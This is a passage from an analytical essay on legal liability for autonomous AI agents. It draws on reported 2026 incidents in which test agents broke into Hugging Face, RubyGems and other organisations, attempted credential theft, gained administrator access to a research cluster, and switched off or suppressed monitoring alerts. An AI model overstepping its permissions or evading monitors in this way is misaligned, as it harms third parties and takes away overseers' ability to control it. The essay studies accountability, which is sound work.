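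### A known, solvent defendant and an uncertain case

The law professor Gabriel Weil explained early on why the breach is such an informative case. OpenAI had identified itself, had publicly described its decision to weaken the models' safeguards, and could afford to pay. Weil nevertheless concludes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that Hugging Face might have lost a lawsuit.

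If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been vicariously liable, however carefully it had hired and trained that person. The law does not treat an AI agent as an employee, so Hugging Face would have had to prove that people at OpenAI were negligent. But nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in testing such a model, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Weil thought that even the decision to relax the safeguards might count as reasonable, given the value of knowing what the models can do.

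Weil wrote this in late July, and details OpenAI published a month later make the negligence case look stronger. OpenAI already used automated monitors on many of its training runs to check agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not use them on this test. It estimates that the monitoring system it had in place by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

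This would be awkward for OpenAI in court. The firm had a good reason to switch off filters that would have kept the models from showing their full abilities, but a monitor that only alerts staff would not have distorted the measurement. Extending a system that was already running would presumably have cost little compared with the harm at stake, and a court applying the Learned Hand test would make that comparison. On 27 June, the staff on call knew enough to stop the run but let it continue.

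OpenAI has answers to this. The estimate concerns the monitoring it had in August, which may be better than what it had in June. Nobody knew about the flaws that let the agents out, including the company that made the software. The leaders of the response in early July did not yet know what the agents' messages to one another meant, and warnings are easier to interpret in hindsight. A court could reasonably rule for either side, so the q in the firm's calculation may have been well below 1 even though the defendant's name, money and records were all available.

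Blame was easier to assign in this case than it will be in most, because OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once: it had trained the models, built the test environment and set the task. Only the maker of the faulty software could share the blame. If a start-up's customer had set the task and another company had supplied the model, Hugging Face would have had to work out each party's share of the blame before it could prove anything against any of them.

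### How little was lost

The harm was small for an attack of this sophistication. The agents reached five customer datasets and some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face could replace the credentials and rebuild the affected machines. It found no tampering with its public models, and it checked that its published software was clean. That check was important because people install this software on their own computers, and self-propagating code hidden in it could have spread from there.

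Even here, some of OpenAI's agents did something hard to undo by copying private test data into a public dataset. Nobody can be sure of recovering every copy that others may have made, but the data could not spread by itself. The agents happened to be seeking only the answers to a test, and Weil describes the harm as compensable, but points out that the same escape could have struck critical infrastructure and caused more damage than any developer could pay for.

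The breach is therefore decent evidence about how hard it is to find a defendant and prove fault, but it provides almost no evidence about a release that nobody can recall, where the firm may be bankrupt before the first hearing.

### What the firms changed, and why

Other laboratories soon reported similar incidents. Novak notes that OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to audit its own tests. Anthropic then reported that its models had hacked into three other organisations, one of them through the malicious package on PyPI. Meta disclosed that a misconfigured test had let one of its models reach the internet and hack another company, and Google made a similar disclosure. Anthropic had not noticed its own incidents before the audit, which suggests that the chance of detection had been low across much of the industry.

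OpenAI also searched for other incidents, and by the end of September it had notified over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). The search covered about 50 petabytes of data, used some 7,000 graphics processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. A firm that only wanted to minimise its liability might not have looked so hard, unless it feared that somebody else would find the incidents first.

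OpenAI also locked away the research prototype and paused some of its training. It now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in every test and reinforcement-learning run that gives tools to a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the decision of 27 June might have gone the other way if the alert had been rated that severe. This is OpenAI's own account, though the costs and delays to its research seem real.

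The lawsuits cannot have caused these changes, because OpenAI announced all of them by 26 August, a month before LASST sued and before California opened its formal investigation. The prospect of lawsuits might have caused them, since Delangue was calling the attack a crime on television in July. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that agents might create large legal risks that are hard to predict. This shows that its lawyers had thought about liability, but not that anybody ran a test differently as a result.

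There are other good explanations. The agents had also attacked OpenAI, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. Any firm would want to stop that, with or without a law against it. OpenAI said it added the new safeguards because of the breach and the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. Publicity seems to have mattered too. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, slowed the firm's development in September, he wrote that the world "deserves confidence" in American AI companies, as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Anthropic began its audit after a rival's embarrassment, about two months before LASST sued over the breach.

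The timing alone suggests that publicity and self-protection explain OpenAI's early changes better than the courts do. Both motives depended on a breach that became famous and reached OpenAI's own computers, so the company would have had much less reason to act if an agent had quietly harmed strangers.

It is also unclear how well the new precautions work. OpenAI has relied heavily on monitoring since July, but according to California's complaint, the firm reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

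## Finding the person behind an agent, and reaching them

Hugging Face could identify its attacker only after OpenAI came forward. Other victims cannot count on a confession, and if they can't identify the attacker, they have nobody to sue.

The q in the precaution formula, a firm's chance of being held liable, is the product of three other chances:

q = i × r × f

Here i is the chance that somebody identifies the firm, r is the chance that a court with power over the identified firm can hear the case under a law that covers the act, and f is the chance that the court then finds the firm liable.

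Since r and f cannot exceed 1, q is never higher than i. The coding firm in the earlier example needed a q of at least 0.8 under strict liability before its approval step was worth buying. It will therefore skip the step if victims can trace fewer than four in five harmful packages, even if every judge would rule against it. Strict liability can raise f but not i. Raising the damages to compensate soon becomes unrealistic. At an i of 0.05, a $1 billion accident would require damages of at least $20 billion.

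The threat also depends on what the firm's managers expect beforehand. If they believe that nobody could trace a package to them, they have no financial reason to pay for the approval step, even if an investigator later does.

### A false name in the logs

Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for a reliable link from an AI system's action to a responsible human or firm. They compare it to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. The link doesn't prove that the person or firm did anything wrong, but a court cannot consider that question until it knows who they are.

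Their story of the household with the slow internet connection shows how easily the link between an agent and the person behind it can break. The family's assistant, Claude, starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service built on another company's model, GPT-7, while a group of small agents running on Qwen, a free Chinese model, examines the routers. Amazon's Alexa coordinates the work, and a network-mapping service called MeshBoost supplies data. By the time the FBI arrives, the Qwen agents have shut down, and MeshBoost's operators say that it only relays what users send. The logs show that "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes, but nobody admits to running that agent.

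Any program could have written that name. A stranger may have removed the safeguards from a copy of GPT-7 and told it to take over home networks. It might then have started fifteen Qwen agents, which tricked an innocent Claude. An investigator who trusted the log would waste time on Anthropic, which makes Claude. Mistakes like this weaken deterrence because the culprit escapes, and because a firm that expects to be blamed for other people's agents gains less from being careful with its own.

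Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who makes or uses agents, not only criminals, risks liability and therefore prefers, other things being equal, that their agents be hard to trace. People have always had this motive, but hiding used to take more work. Arbel and colleagues estimate that starting another copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity.

However, a deployer needs logs to find faults in its product, and a careful firm may want them to prove that it was careful. The second reason is stronger under negligence, where good records can win the case, than under strict liability, where they may only help the victim find the firm. Courts could strengthen that reason by presuming the worst about a firm that kept no logs, but they would first have to find the firm some other way.

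### Agents with no known developer or deployer

The economist Shruti Rajagopalan sorts AI deployments into three kinds in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. In the first, one firm builds and deploys the agent, as OpenAI did in its tests. In the second, the developer and the deployer are separate but known, like the large AI company and the start-up in the coding example. In the third, nobody can identify either the developer or the deployer.

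Rajagopalan tests five liability doctrines on each kind of deployment and finds that all five fail for anonymous deployments, because nobody is there to bear responsibility. Agency law holds a principal liable for those who act on its behalf, but a victim who cannot find the principal cannot use it. Product liability applies to whoever made or sold a defective product. Enterprise liability holds a business liable for accidents its activities cause. Negligence requires a careless person, and even under strict liability a court must have a defendant to rule against.

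The law has dealt with non-human persons, including companies, Hindu idols and, more recently, rivers, for two thousand years. Rajagopalan notes that each acts through human officeholders, whom a court can find, question and replace. An anonymous agent has no such officeholder.

Open-weight models are the most likely source of anonymous agents, because anyone can download one and run it on a private computer. When a company does this under its own name, the developer and deployer are both known. But someone could run the model at home, send the agent out through hijacked computers and then delete everything. An investigator may recognise the model from the way it writes code, and so learn who trained it, but not which of its many thousands of downloaders ran it. The developer has no customer account or log to hand over. If the user has retrained the model, even the developer may be hard to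 identify.

In many of these cases, then, only the deployer is missing. A victim could still sue the developer, but the developer could not monitor or stop the agent and may have published the model years earlier.

These categories depend as much on what people know as on how someone set up the agent. A deployment can start out anonymous and stop being so once someone identifies the person behind it.

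### How researchers traced the RubyGems attack

In May 2026 somebody flooded RubyGems, the public registry for software written in Ruby, with malicious packages. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* reports that new accounts appeared every two to three minutes from 11 May, and that the registry had to close registration for four days. The attack looked like the work of ordinary criminals. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* reported at the time that the attackers had targeted the registry's engineers and staff.

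Strangely, though, many of the packages fetched documents from British local council websites that anyone could have read in a browser. They did so by running code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, which automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages.

Four months later, on 11 September, a nonprofit called Nightingale Collective attributed the attack to agents that OpenAI had been testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* describes its evidence. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or listed it as their author, and a language model seemed to have written the code. Nightingale had also just studied another swarm of agents, which had turned a little-known German wiki into a message board. The two swarms had opened 49 of the same files, and 1,397 of the RubyGems packages mentioned a web-reading service that the wiki agents had used heavily.

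The software developer Simon Willison weighed these clues in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026) and found the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing, because OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own. That seems right, since an impostor could easily have put "oai" in a package name but would have struggled to copy the wiki agents' behavior, which hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known about in May.

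OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to get onto the internet, for what it called "benign tasks", according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. That settles whose agents they were, but it is less clear how much harm they did. The researchers say the agents tried to steal users' credentials through a previously unknown flaw, which RubyGems did not fix until July. RubyGems found no evidence that the attempts had worked, and it could not tell from its own investigation whether AI agents had made the packages.

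Nightingale Collective understood from people around RubyGems that OpenAI had never told the registry about the attack. Willison sees two possible explanations, both bad. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face breach, or it knew and kept quiet. If OpenAI could not find it, even a rich developer with a strong reason to search may not know what its agents have done. If OpenAI kept quiet, identifying who was behind the attack depended on a few outsiders who happened to be studying a similar case.

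Those outsiders were also lucky that the agents made no effort to hide. Some even put words such as "hack" and "evil" in their file names. As in the Hugging Face breach, recognising the agents as OpenAI's was enough to find everyone responsible. With a commercial agent, the same clues might lead only to the developer. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide from the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes the rest of the chain: the vendor who packaged the model, the business that gave the agent its passwords, and the employee who started it, sometimes without the business's lawyers or IT staff knowing about it. Investigators would need usable records from each of them in turn.

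### Two worms whose suspects never stood trial

Identifying the principal is not always enough because, as Arbel and colleagues note, the principal may be dead or beyond the court's jurisdiction. Two of the most damaging pieces of self-propagating code ever released show that the chance of reaching the person responsible (r) can be close to zero even when the chance of identifying them (i) is close to 1.

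The ILOVEYOU worm began to spread on 4 May 2000 as an email attachment that looked like a love letter. When someone opened it, the program overwrote files and mailed itself to everyone in the victim's address book. It reached millions of computers within days, and estimates of the damage ran to billions of dollars. Investigators traced it within a few days to an apartment in Manila and a former computing student, Onel de Guzman. But the Philippines had no law against releasing such a program. Prosecutors tried a statute on credit-card and password fraud, then dropped the charges that August. The country had passed a law against computer viruses in June, but it couldn't be applied to something done in May. Extradition was no help either, because it normally requires the act to be a crime in both countries. About twenty years later, de Guzman told a journalist that he had written the worm.

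Many countries, including the Philippines, have since passed computer-crime laws, which has narrowed that gap. But these laws can't bring suspects to trial when they work for a state that won't extradite them, as happened after the NotPetya attack. In June 2017 attackers hid the NotPetya worm in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread through company networks around the world, scrambling data beyond recovery, and halted work at the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The British and American governments publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and in October 2020 an American grand jury indicted six named Russian military intelligence officers. No court has tried any of them. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, and the prosecutors say the officers carried out the attack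 as part of their jobs.

The indictment still means the officers can no longer travel safely to countries that might arrest them. That is a small penalty for $10 billion of damage, and their employer probably does not mind it.

Commercial AI developers are easier to reach than these officers. OpenAI has offices, bank accounts and customers in California, and a foreign developer that sells to Americans usually has assets in the United States that a court can seize. Courts would have much more trouble reaching a user abroad who runs a downloaded model, or a foreign developer that gives its model away and has no business in the victim's country.

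### Tying each agent to a named operator

Several proposals would raise i by making agents carry identification. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving each running copy of an AI system a unique identifier attached to information such as who deployed it and which other copies it started. Existing records are cruder. For example, the access key that a program uses on a website usually identifies a user or a device, and only on that site.

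The links between copies matter most for short-lived agents. Suppose a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and it starts several sub-agents at different AI companies. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID next to its calls. After victims complain, the police follow the links back to the first agent and then, with a warrant if necessary, to the user. This works even if the agents no longer exist, as long as somebody has kept the records.

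Chan and colleagues note that the police could also ask internet providers to trace the calls, so IDs might only save time here. But the time saved may be enough to decide a case if providers delete their records after a few months.

Identification also needs good logs. Srinivasan (2026) notes that the US standards agency NIST made agent identity a research priority in February 2026, and that the open-source project OpenTelemetry has published a common format for recording an agent's actions across a chain of systems. If all the companies in the household story had used such a format, the FBI could at least have compared their logs.

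IDs can also mislead investigators. A digital signature can show that a known company issued an ID, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could steal IDs or compromise the authorities that certify them. The worry is realistic, since Anthropic's model used stolen credentials in the PyPI incident. Chan and colleagues add that false accusations could fall on people who lack the means to defend themselves, and advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive.

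Privacy is another objection, because a permanent record of everything a person's agents do would reveal a great deal about that person. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) suggest something like a licence plate. Each agent would carry a code that means nothing to strangers. A registry would record which person or firm is behind the agent, and would disclose sensitive details only through a legal process if the agent caused harm. The system is meant to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years. But checking the code would be optional, and a website could ignore identity entirely. That is a serious weakness if the aim is to raise i, because the victim of a spreading program is often a stranger who never had the chance to ask for a code.

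In the United States, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that it would require providers to link each agent to the identity of its human operator. The Federal Trade Commission would keep a list of approved providers and could remove those that broke the rules, but it could not stop platforms from dealing with the removed providers. The bill covers platforms with more than 50 million users a month, which would include the largest shops and social networks but presumably not RubyGems. The summary from Senator Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act*, presents the bill mainly as a competition and consumer protection measure, and these limits make sense for that purpose. The bill would make it easier to find the person behind an unwanted purchase, but would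 do little to help trace the source of a malicious package.

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes attracting people to a registry by offering them limited liability. This might persuade many to identify themselves, which would raise q, but it would also lower D, the damages the firm pays. If a release could do $1 billion of damage, a low cap could leave the firm with less reason to be careful than before, unless courts were quick to set the cap aside.

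IDs could make a difference for an ordinary firm that runs agents on a commercial service. If they raised i from 0.5 to 0.9, and the rest of the case were certain, the approval step would save the coding firm $450,000 a year in expected liability, more than its cost of $400,000. This assumes the agent has to show its ID at the right moment. The runaway package in the coding example passed through a public registry, which could have recorded who published it. Once the package was copying itself from machine to machine, nobody would have checked for an ID. If the agent had instead put the package directly on a computer it could log in to, even the first step might have gone unrecorded.

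The RubyGems agents raise a further difficulty, because a firm may not bother to give IDs to test agents that it never expects to reach the internet. A registry could turn away anyone without an ID, but that would make an ID a condition of operating without helping to find culprits. Chan and colleagues recommend milder treatment for now, such as limiting how fast an unidentified agent can use a service. That might have slowed the flood of new accounts without revealing who was behind it.

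The people investigators most need to find have the most reason to avoid these measures. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave out the ID, and can break the link between two copies by pasting the first one's work into the second by hand. The proposals would therefore raise i most for firms that were already fairly easy to find, and hardly at all for people who hide. They would not change r, because identifying people does not make them easier to reach. American prosecutors, for example, have known the names of the NotPetya suspects since at least 2020.

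## Proving fault when no person intended the act

A victim who has identified a firm and brought it to court still has to win the case. The chance of winning, f in q = i × r × f, depends on what the victim or a prosecutor must prove about the people at the firm. The burden is heaviest in criminal law, where a conviction usually requires proof of a guilty state of mind.

### What the hacking statute requires

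The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (current text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*). It covers nearly every computer on the internet, because a "protected computer" includes any machine that affects interstate or foreign commerce. Four of its offences might seem to fit a runaway agent.

| Offence | Act and state of mind | State of mind about damage | Usual maximum prison term, first offence |
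|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtaining information | None, as no damage is needed | 1 year, or 5 if done for gain |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program or command | Intent | 10 years |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation | Recklessness | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation | None | 1 year |

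The 10-year and 5-year prison terms for damage apply only when the harm is serious, such as $5,000 of losses within a year or damage to ten computers, both of which a spreading worm would soon cause.

Under the usual American definition, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. This definition could cover a firm that tests a hacking model with its safeguards off, so (a)(5)(B) attracted attention after the breaches of 2026. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points to the provision's "built-in recklessness standard" and suggests that the provision could apply to a company that deliberately disables a model's safeguards while leaving the model connected to a network.

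Recklessness alone is not enough to prove reckless damage to a protected computer. The Ninth Circuit's *15.28 Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model jury instruction, first requires the government to prove intentional access without authorisation. Recklessness is the second requirement and concerns only the damage. A firm can be extremely reckless about its safeguards without any of its staff having meant to enter a stranger's computer.

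The offence in (a)(5)(A) does not mention access, and a firm whose agents publish packages all day arguably knowingly causes the transmission of programs. But the offence also requires intent to cause damage. All four provisions therefore require somebody to have intended either the entry or the damage, and nobody intended either in the runaway package example.

Justice Department policy makes prosecution even harder, because prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present Act for hacks like these.

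Victims can also sue under the Act, but only over a violation of it, so they face the same problem of intent. Congress barred suits under the Act for negligent software design, so a victim who wants to argue carelessness has to rely on ordinary negligence law.

### The worm that spread too fast

The best-known conviction under the Act involved self-propagating code that did far more damage than its author wanted. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, wrote a worm in 1988 to show how weak network security was. The worm could get into a machine through flaws in two common programs, through a feature that let trusted users move between computers without a password, or by guessing passwords.

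Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing. Several copies would slow a computer down and eventually crash it, so the worm checked each machine for an existing copy. Morris worried that other programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He also designed each copy to stop running when somebody shut the computer down, which typically happened every week or two.

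Robert Morris underestimated how often his worm would check the same machine for an existing copy. On 2 November 1988 he released it from a computer at MIT, to hide that it came from Cornell, and soon saw it spreading much faster than he had expected. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or froze. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

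At the time, the relevant provision punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby damages information or prevents its use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued on appeal that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. He had meant to get into the computers but not to stop anyone from using them.

The appeal court rejected this, mainly because Congress had changed the wording of the law. The 1984 version put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced it with "intentionally", which appeared only once, before the access. Congress said it was requiring intent in order to protect people who accidentally access somebody else's files, so its stated concern was about access. Morris had some evidence for his reading, since a House committee had called the offence a "malicious damage"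 felony, but the judges gave more weight to the wording.

Morris also argued that, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, he had at most exceeded his authorised access. The court answered that he had exploited holes in the programs instead of using them for their intended function, and had built the worm to reach computers where he had no account.

Congress has since rewritten the provision. Morris's conduct would now fall under (a)(5)(B) if he consciously ignored the risk of crashing the machines, or under (a)(5)(C) if he did not.

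### Why the ruling does not reach the coding firm

Morris was wrong about how often his worm would copy itself, but he intended it to enter other people's computers and had designed every method of entry. It did not matter that he could not have named most of the machines.

Under the Morris ruling, a prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone intended the damage, but must still prove that somebody intended the unauthorized access. In the coding example, nobody intended it. The freelancer had permission to use the client's machines, and the agent added the copying routine without being asked.

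The legislative history that counted against Morris would even help the start-up. The Senate committee explained that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, and no one could prove anything worse than carelessness against the start-up.

The result changes if a person wants the break-in. A freelancer who told the agent to write a worm and release it would be in much the same position as Morris. An engineer who let an agent carry on after finding that it had entered a stranger's computer would have a much weaker defence, because the access was arguably intentional from then on.

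A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, considered a similar question in August 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser that can shop for its user, and it kept letting users send the browser to Amazon after Amazon had forbidden it. Amazon won a preliminary order against Perplexity under the hacking statute, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the order. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the ruling treats a person, not the software, as the one who accesses a computer under the statute, and the difficulty is working out which person. In Amazon's case, shoppers had sent the browser to its site, but in the coding example a court might find no person who chose to enter the strangers' computers.

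When nobody asked for the release, f is therefore close to zero in criminal law, and a longer maximum sentence would add almost nothing to the threat. Techdirt also relays a suggestion that prosecutors would have an easier case if agents had attacked critical infrastructure, or would be keener to bring one if the agents belonged to a Chinese company. Greater damage might well persuade prosecutors to try, but intent would still be missing.

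Prosecutors who must prove a guilty mind may also charge whichever person was closest to the harm. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe how an Uber test car killed someone in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The case gives safety drivers a strong reason to watch the road but gives the system's designers much less reason to change it.

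### Offences that a careless firm could commit

Legislatures could create an offence that does not require anyone to have intended the break-in. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers a user who gives an agent a lawful goal that the agent pursues by committing a crime. Krook would hold users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would create strict-liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm. These changes would raise f sharply, but they would also make a criminal of a freelancer who had taken every sensible precaution. That is hard to justify when the law could make the same person pay damages instead.

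Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, prefer to look for fault in the decision to deploy the agent. A firm that knowingly puts an agent into a dangerous setting without adequate safeguards may be reckless even if it did not foresee the particular harm. They suggest endangerment offences which, like reckless endangerment of a person, punish creating an unjustifiable risk whether or not harm follows.

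Such an offence is unusually well suited to releases that cannot be reversed. An inspector could find the start-up's unattended access to the public registry before any package was released, so prosecutors would not have to trace a worm back to a session that ended months earlier. The offence could therefore raise i as well as f. Gervais and Nay warn that broad offences of this kind could discourage innovation, and want criminal law to remain a last resort. A legislature would also have to define an inadequate safeguard clearly enough for an engineer to recognise one in advance.

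### Why an employer answers for an employee

At a Senate hearing in the autumn of 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on what happened at OpenAI that summer. Johnson quotes Ohm as saying that the result would read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession.

The comparison with employees is even more important in civil law, where vicarious liability can make an employer liable for an employee's wrongs. But the employee must first have breached a legal duty owed to the victim. Weil points out that an AI system has no legal duties, so it cannot commit a wrong for which an employer would be liable. Mukherjee and Chang add that an agency relationship legally requires two persons who both consent to it, and software cannot consent.

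Gervais and Nay are more optimistic about existing law. American statutes already bind a firm to contracts made by its "electronic agents", even if no human reviewed the deal. They argue that the same principle should cover harm. A principal who gives an agent wide discretion normally bears the risk of how the agent uses it, and an instruction to get the software running by any available means would be very wide discretion. This is a good argument for changing the law on accidents. But a business that trades through software has chosen to be bound by its deals, while the owner of an infected computer has no contract with anyone and no equivalent statute to rely on.

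Even if courts treated agents as employees, firms would not have to pay for all the harm their agents caused. In Weil's example, a nightclub must pay if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm by being too rough while working the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were like the bouncer working the door, since they broke into Hugging Face to get the test score that OpenAI had asked for. An agent pursuing a goal it had picked up by accident in training would be more like the bouncer who left his post.

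Under the employee rule, a developer might escape liability for an agent that copied itself across the internet for reasons unrelated to its task, even though that could be the most dangerous kind of agent. Sykes's economic test favors liability, because the harm would not have happened if the firm had never run the agent.

The employee rule would bring f close to 1 for an agent that breaks in to complete its task, once the victim had shown what the agent did. If the agent had instead abandoned its task, f would again depend on what the victim could prove about the firm's own negligence.

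### What a negligence claimant must prove

Without vicarious liability, the owner of an infected computer has to show that people at the firm were careless. The owner must first show that the firm owed them a duty of care. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) writes that software developers usually have a duty to make reliable software and a duty to tell users how to use it reliably. Both mainly concern customers. There is also a general duty to take reasonable care not to cause strangers physical harm, but a worm may only destroy data and halt sales, and American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

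The claimant must then show that the firm fell below the standard of reasonable care. That standard doesn't require perfection, and Herbosch notes that at some point more testing stops being worthwhile. An agent's quality also can't be judged by a single measure. Herbosch gives the example of a program that looks for tumours in scans. If it misses a tumour, a patient may die, but if it raises too many false alarms, doctors stop using it. Similarly, a coding agent that asks for approval before every command is safe but nearly useless, so a court would have to decide how often it should have asked.

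Weil thinks proving fault is the hardest part of a case against an AI developer. Developers cannot verify that a model will behave as intended, so it is difficult to say what a reasonable developer would have done. Herbosch thinks careful developers should keep accurate logs of how their agents perform. If courts made this part of the standard of care, failing to keep logs would itself be a breach.

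Some scholars argue that AI is too unpredictable for negligence law, which holds people responsible only for foreseeable harm. Herbosch replies that only the category of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it comes about. To be negligent, a hospital need not foresee which scan its program will misread. By the same reasoning, the start-up need not have foreseen a missing package or a copying routine, as long as it could have foreseen that an unsupervised agent might get into computers it had no permission to enter.

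But Herbosch's confidence depends partly on the systems being narrow. A tumour detector can go wrong in only a few ways. Herbosch accepts that the argument weakens as agents become more autonomous and take on more kinds of task, and a coding agent with internet access and a command line can already do many things.

Finally, the claimant must prove causation. The approval step in the earlier example would have halved the chance of a disastrous release, so if a release happens without it, there is a 50 per cent chance that the step would have prevented it. Civil courts normally require a claimant to show that causation is more likely than not, and a victim with only these figures would narrowly lose. If the firm expected every case to end this way, f would be zero and it would have no reason to buy a precaution that is well worth its cost.

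The claim could succeed with better evidence, such as a log showing that a reviewer would have had the copying routine on screen before publication. Herbosch compares the difficulty to medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure that proper treatment would have saved the patient. Some American courts deal with this by awarding damages for the lost chance of recovery. If courts did the same for the worm's victims, the firm would owe compensation for half of the damage.

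### Whether earlier incidents make the next one foreseeable

By the autumn of 2026, four of the largest AI developers had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Several lawyers concluded that the next firm could not claim surprise. The law professor Ryan Calo says in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent but later defendants could not, and that foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". In July, Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking*, a law firm's advice to companies, had already described the central issue as when an agent would go rogue, not whether.

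This argument is convincing for negligence, at least against the large developers. If only the category of harm must be foreseeable, and the category is unauthorised access to strangers' computers, a developer that tests capable agents has had ample warning. The claim is less certain against the freelancer, who may have read none of this. A defence lawyer would also try to define the category more narrowly. In the best-documented incidents, agents broke into particular systems but, as far as the firms have reported, released nothing that kept copying itself. A court might therefore treat a worm as a new kind of accident, but that seems unlikely because a worm also spreads by entering computers without permission.

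Proof that the harm was foreseeable does not establish that the firm was careless. Drivers know that people have accidents in the rain, but they may still drive in it with care. Under the Learned Hand test, the earlier incidents matter because they raise the estimated probability of a break-in, and therefore the amount that a reasonable firm should spend to prevent one. They also show which precautions failed, and a firm that relied on the same ones would be hard to defend.

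Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, extends the argument to crime. Kajunju told Johnson that once agents have hacked strangers several times, another incident is "at a minimum knowing". But knowledge is not enough for the offences that depend on access, which require intent. Congress deliberately replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986.

Ayres and Balkin cite the rule in civil cases that people who act knowing that a result is substantially certain are treated as intending it. Courts are unlikely to find an intention to enter computers from a statistic about many runs, each of which will almost certainly be harmless. Carmakers, for example, are not treated as murderers, even though they can be almost certain that somebody will die in one of their cars this year. The chance of an AI incident can also be high across many runs. Anthropic found three incidents in its review of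 141,006 test runs. If a firm had that record and changed nothing, another 141,006 runs would have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one more incident, which looks like substantial certainty but is still lower than the carmaker's.

Repeated incidents therefore raise f considerably in negligence cases but very little under the present hacking statute. They would matter more under a new endangerment offence, because a firm that has read about several break-ins can hardly deny being aware of the risk.

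### Judging the agent by an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Where a law now requires that a person acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably.

Ayres and Balkin base their position on why the law considers states of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the speaker understood the words might be frightening, because people might otherwise avoid lawful speech for fear of a mistake. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

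The strongest objection to the proposal is that the penalties fall on people, who can lose their liberty and be frightened, rather than on programs. If "intentionally accesses" came to mean "fails to take reasonable care to prevent access", an engineer could become a criminal through an ordinary mistake. The proposal is much easier to accept for damages than for prison, and Ayres and Balkin's two worked examples, defamation and copyright, mostly concern damages.

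Its effect on q depends on the law. A negligence claim already uses an objective standard, so f would hardly change. The change would be large for a victim who sued under the hacking statute, because the victim would no longer need to find a person who meant to break in. But Congress would have to agree, since it has expressly excluded negligent software design from such suits.

### Attributing intent to the agent's conduct

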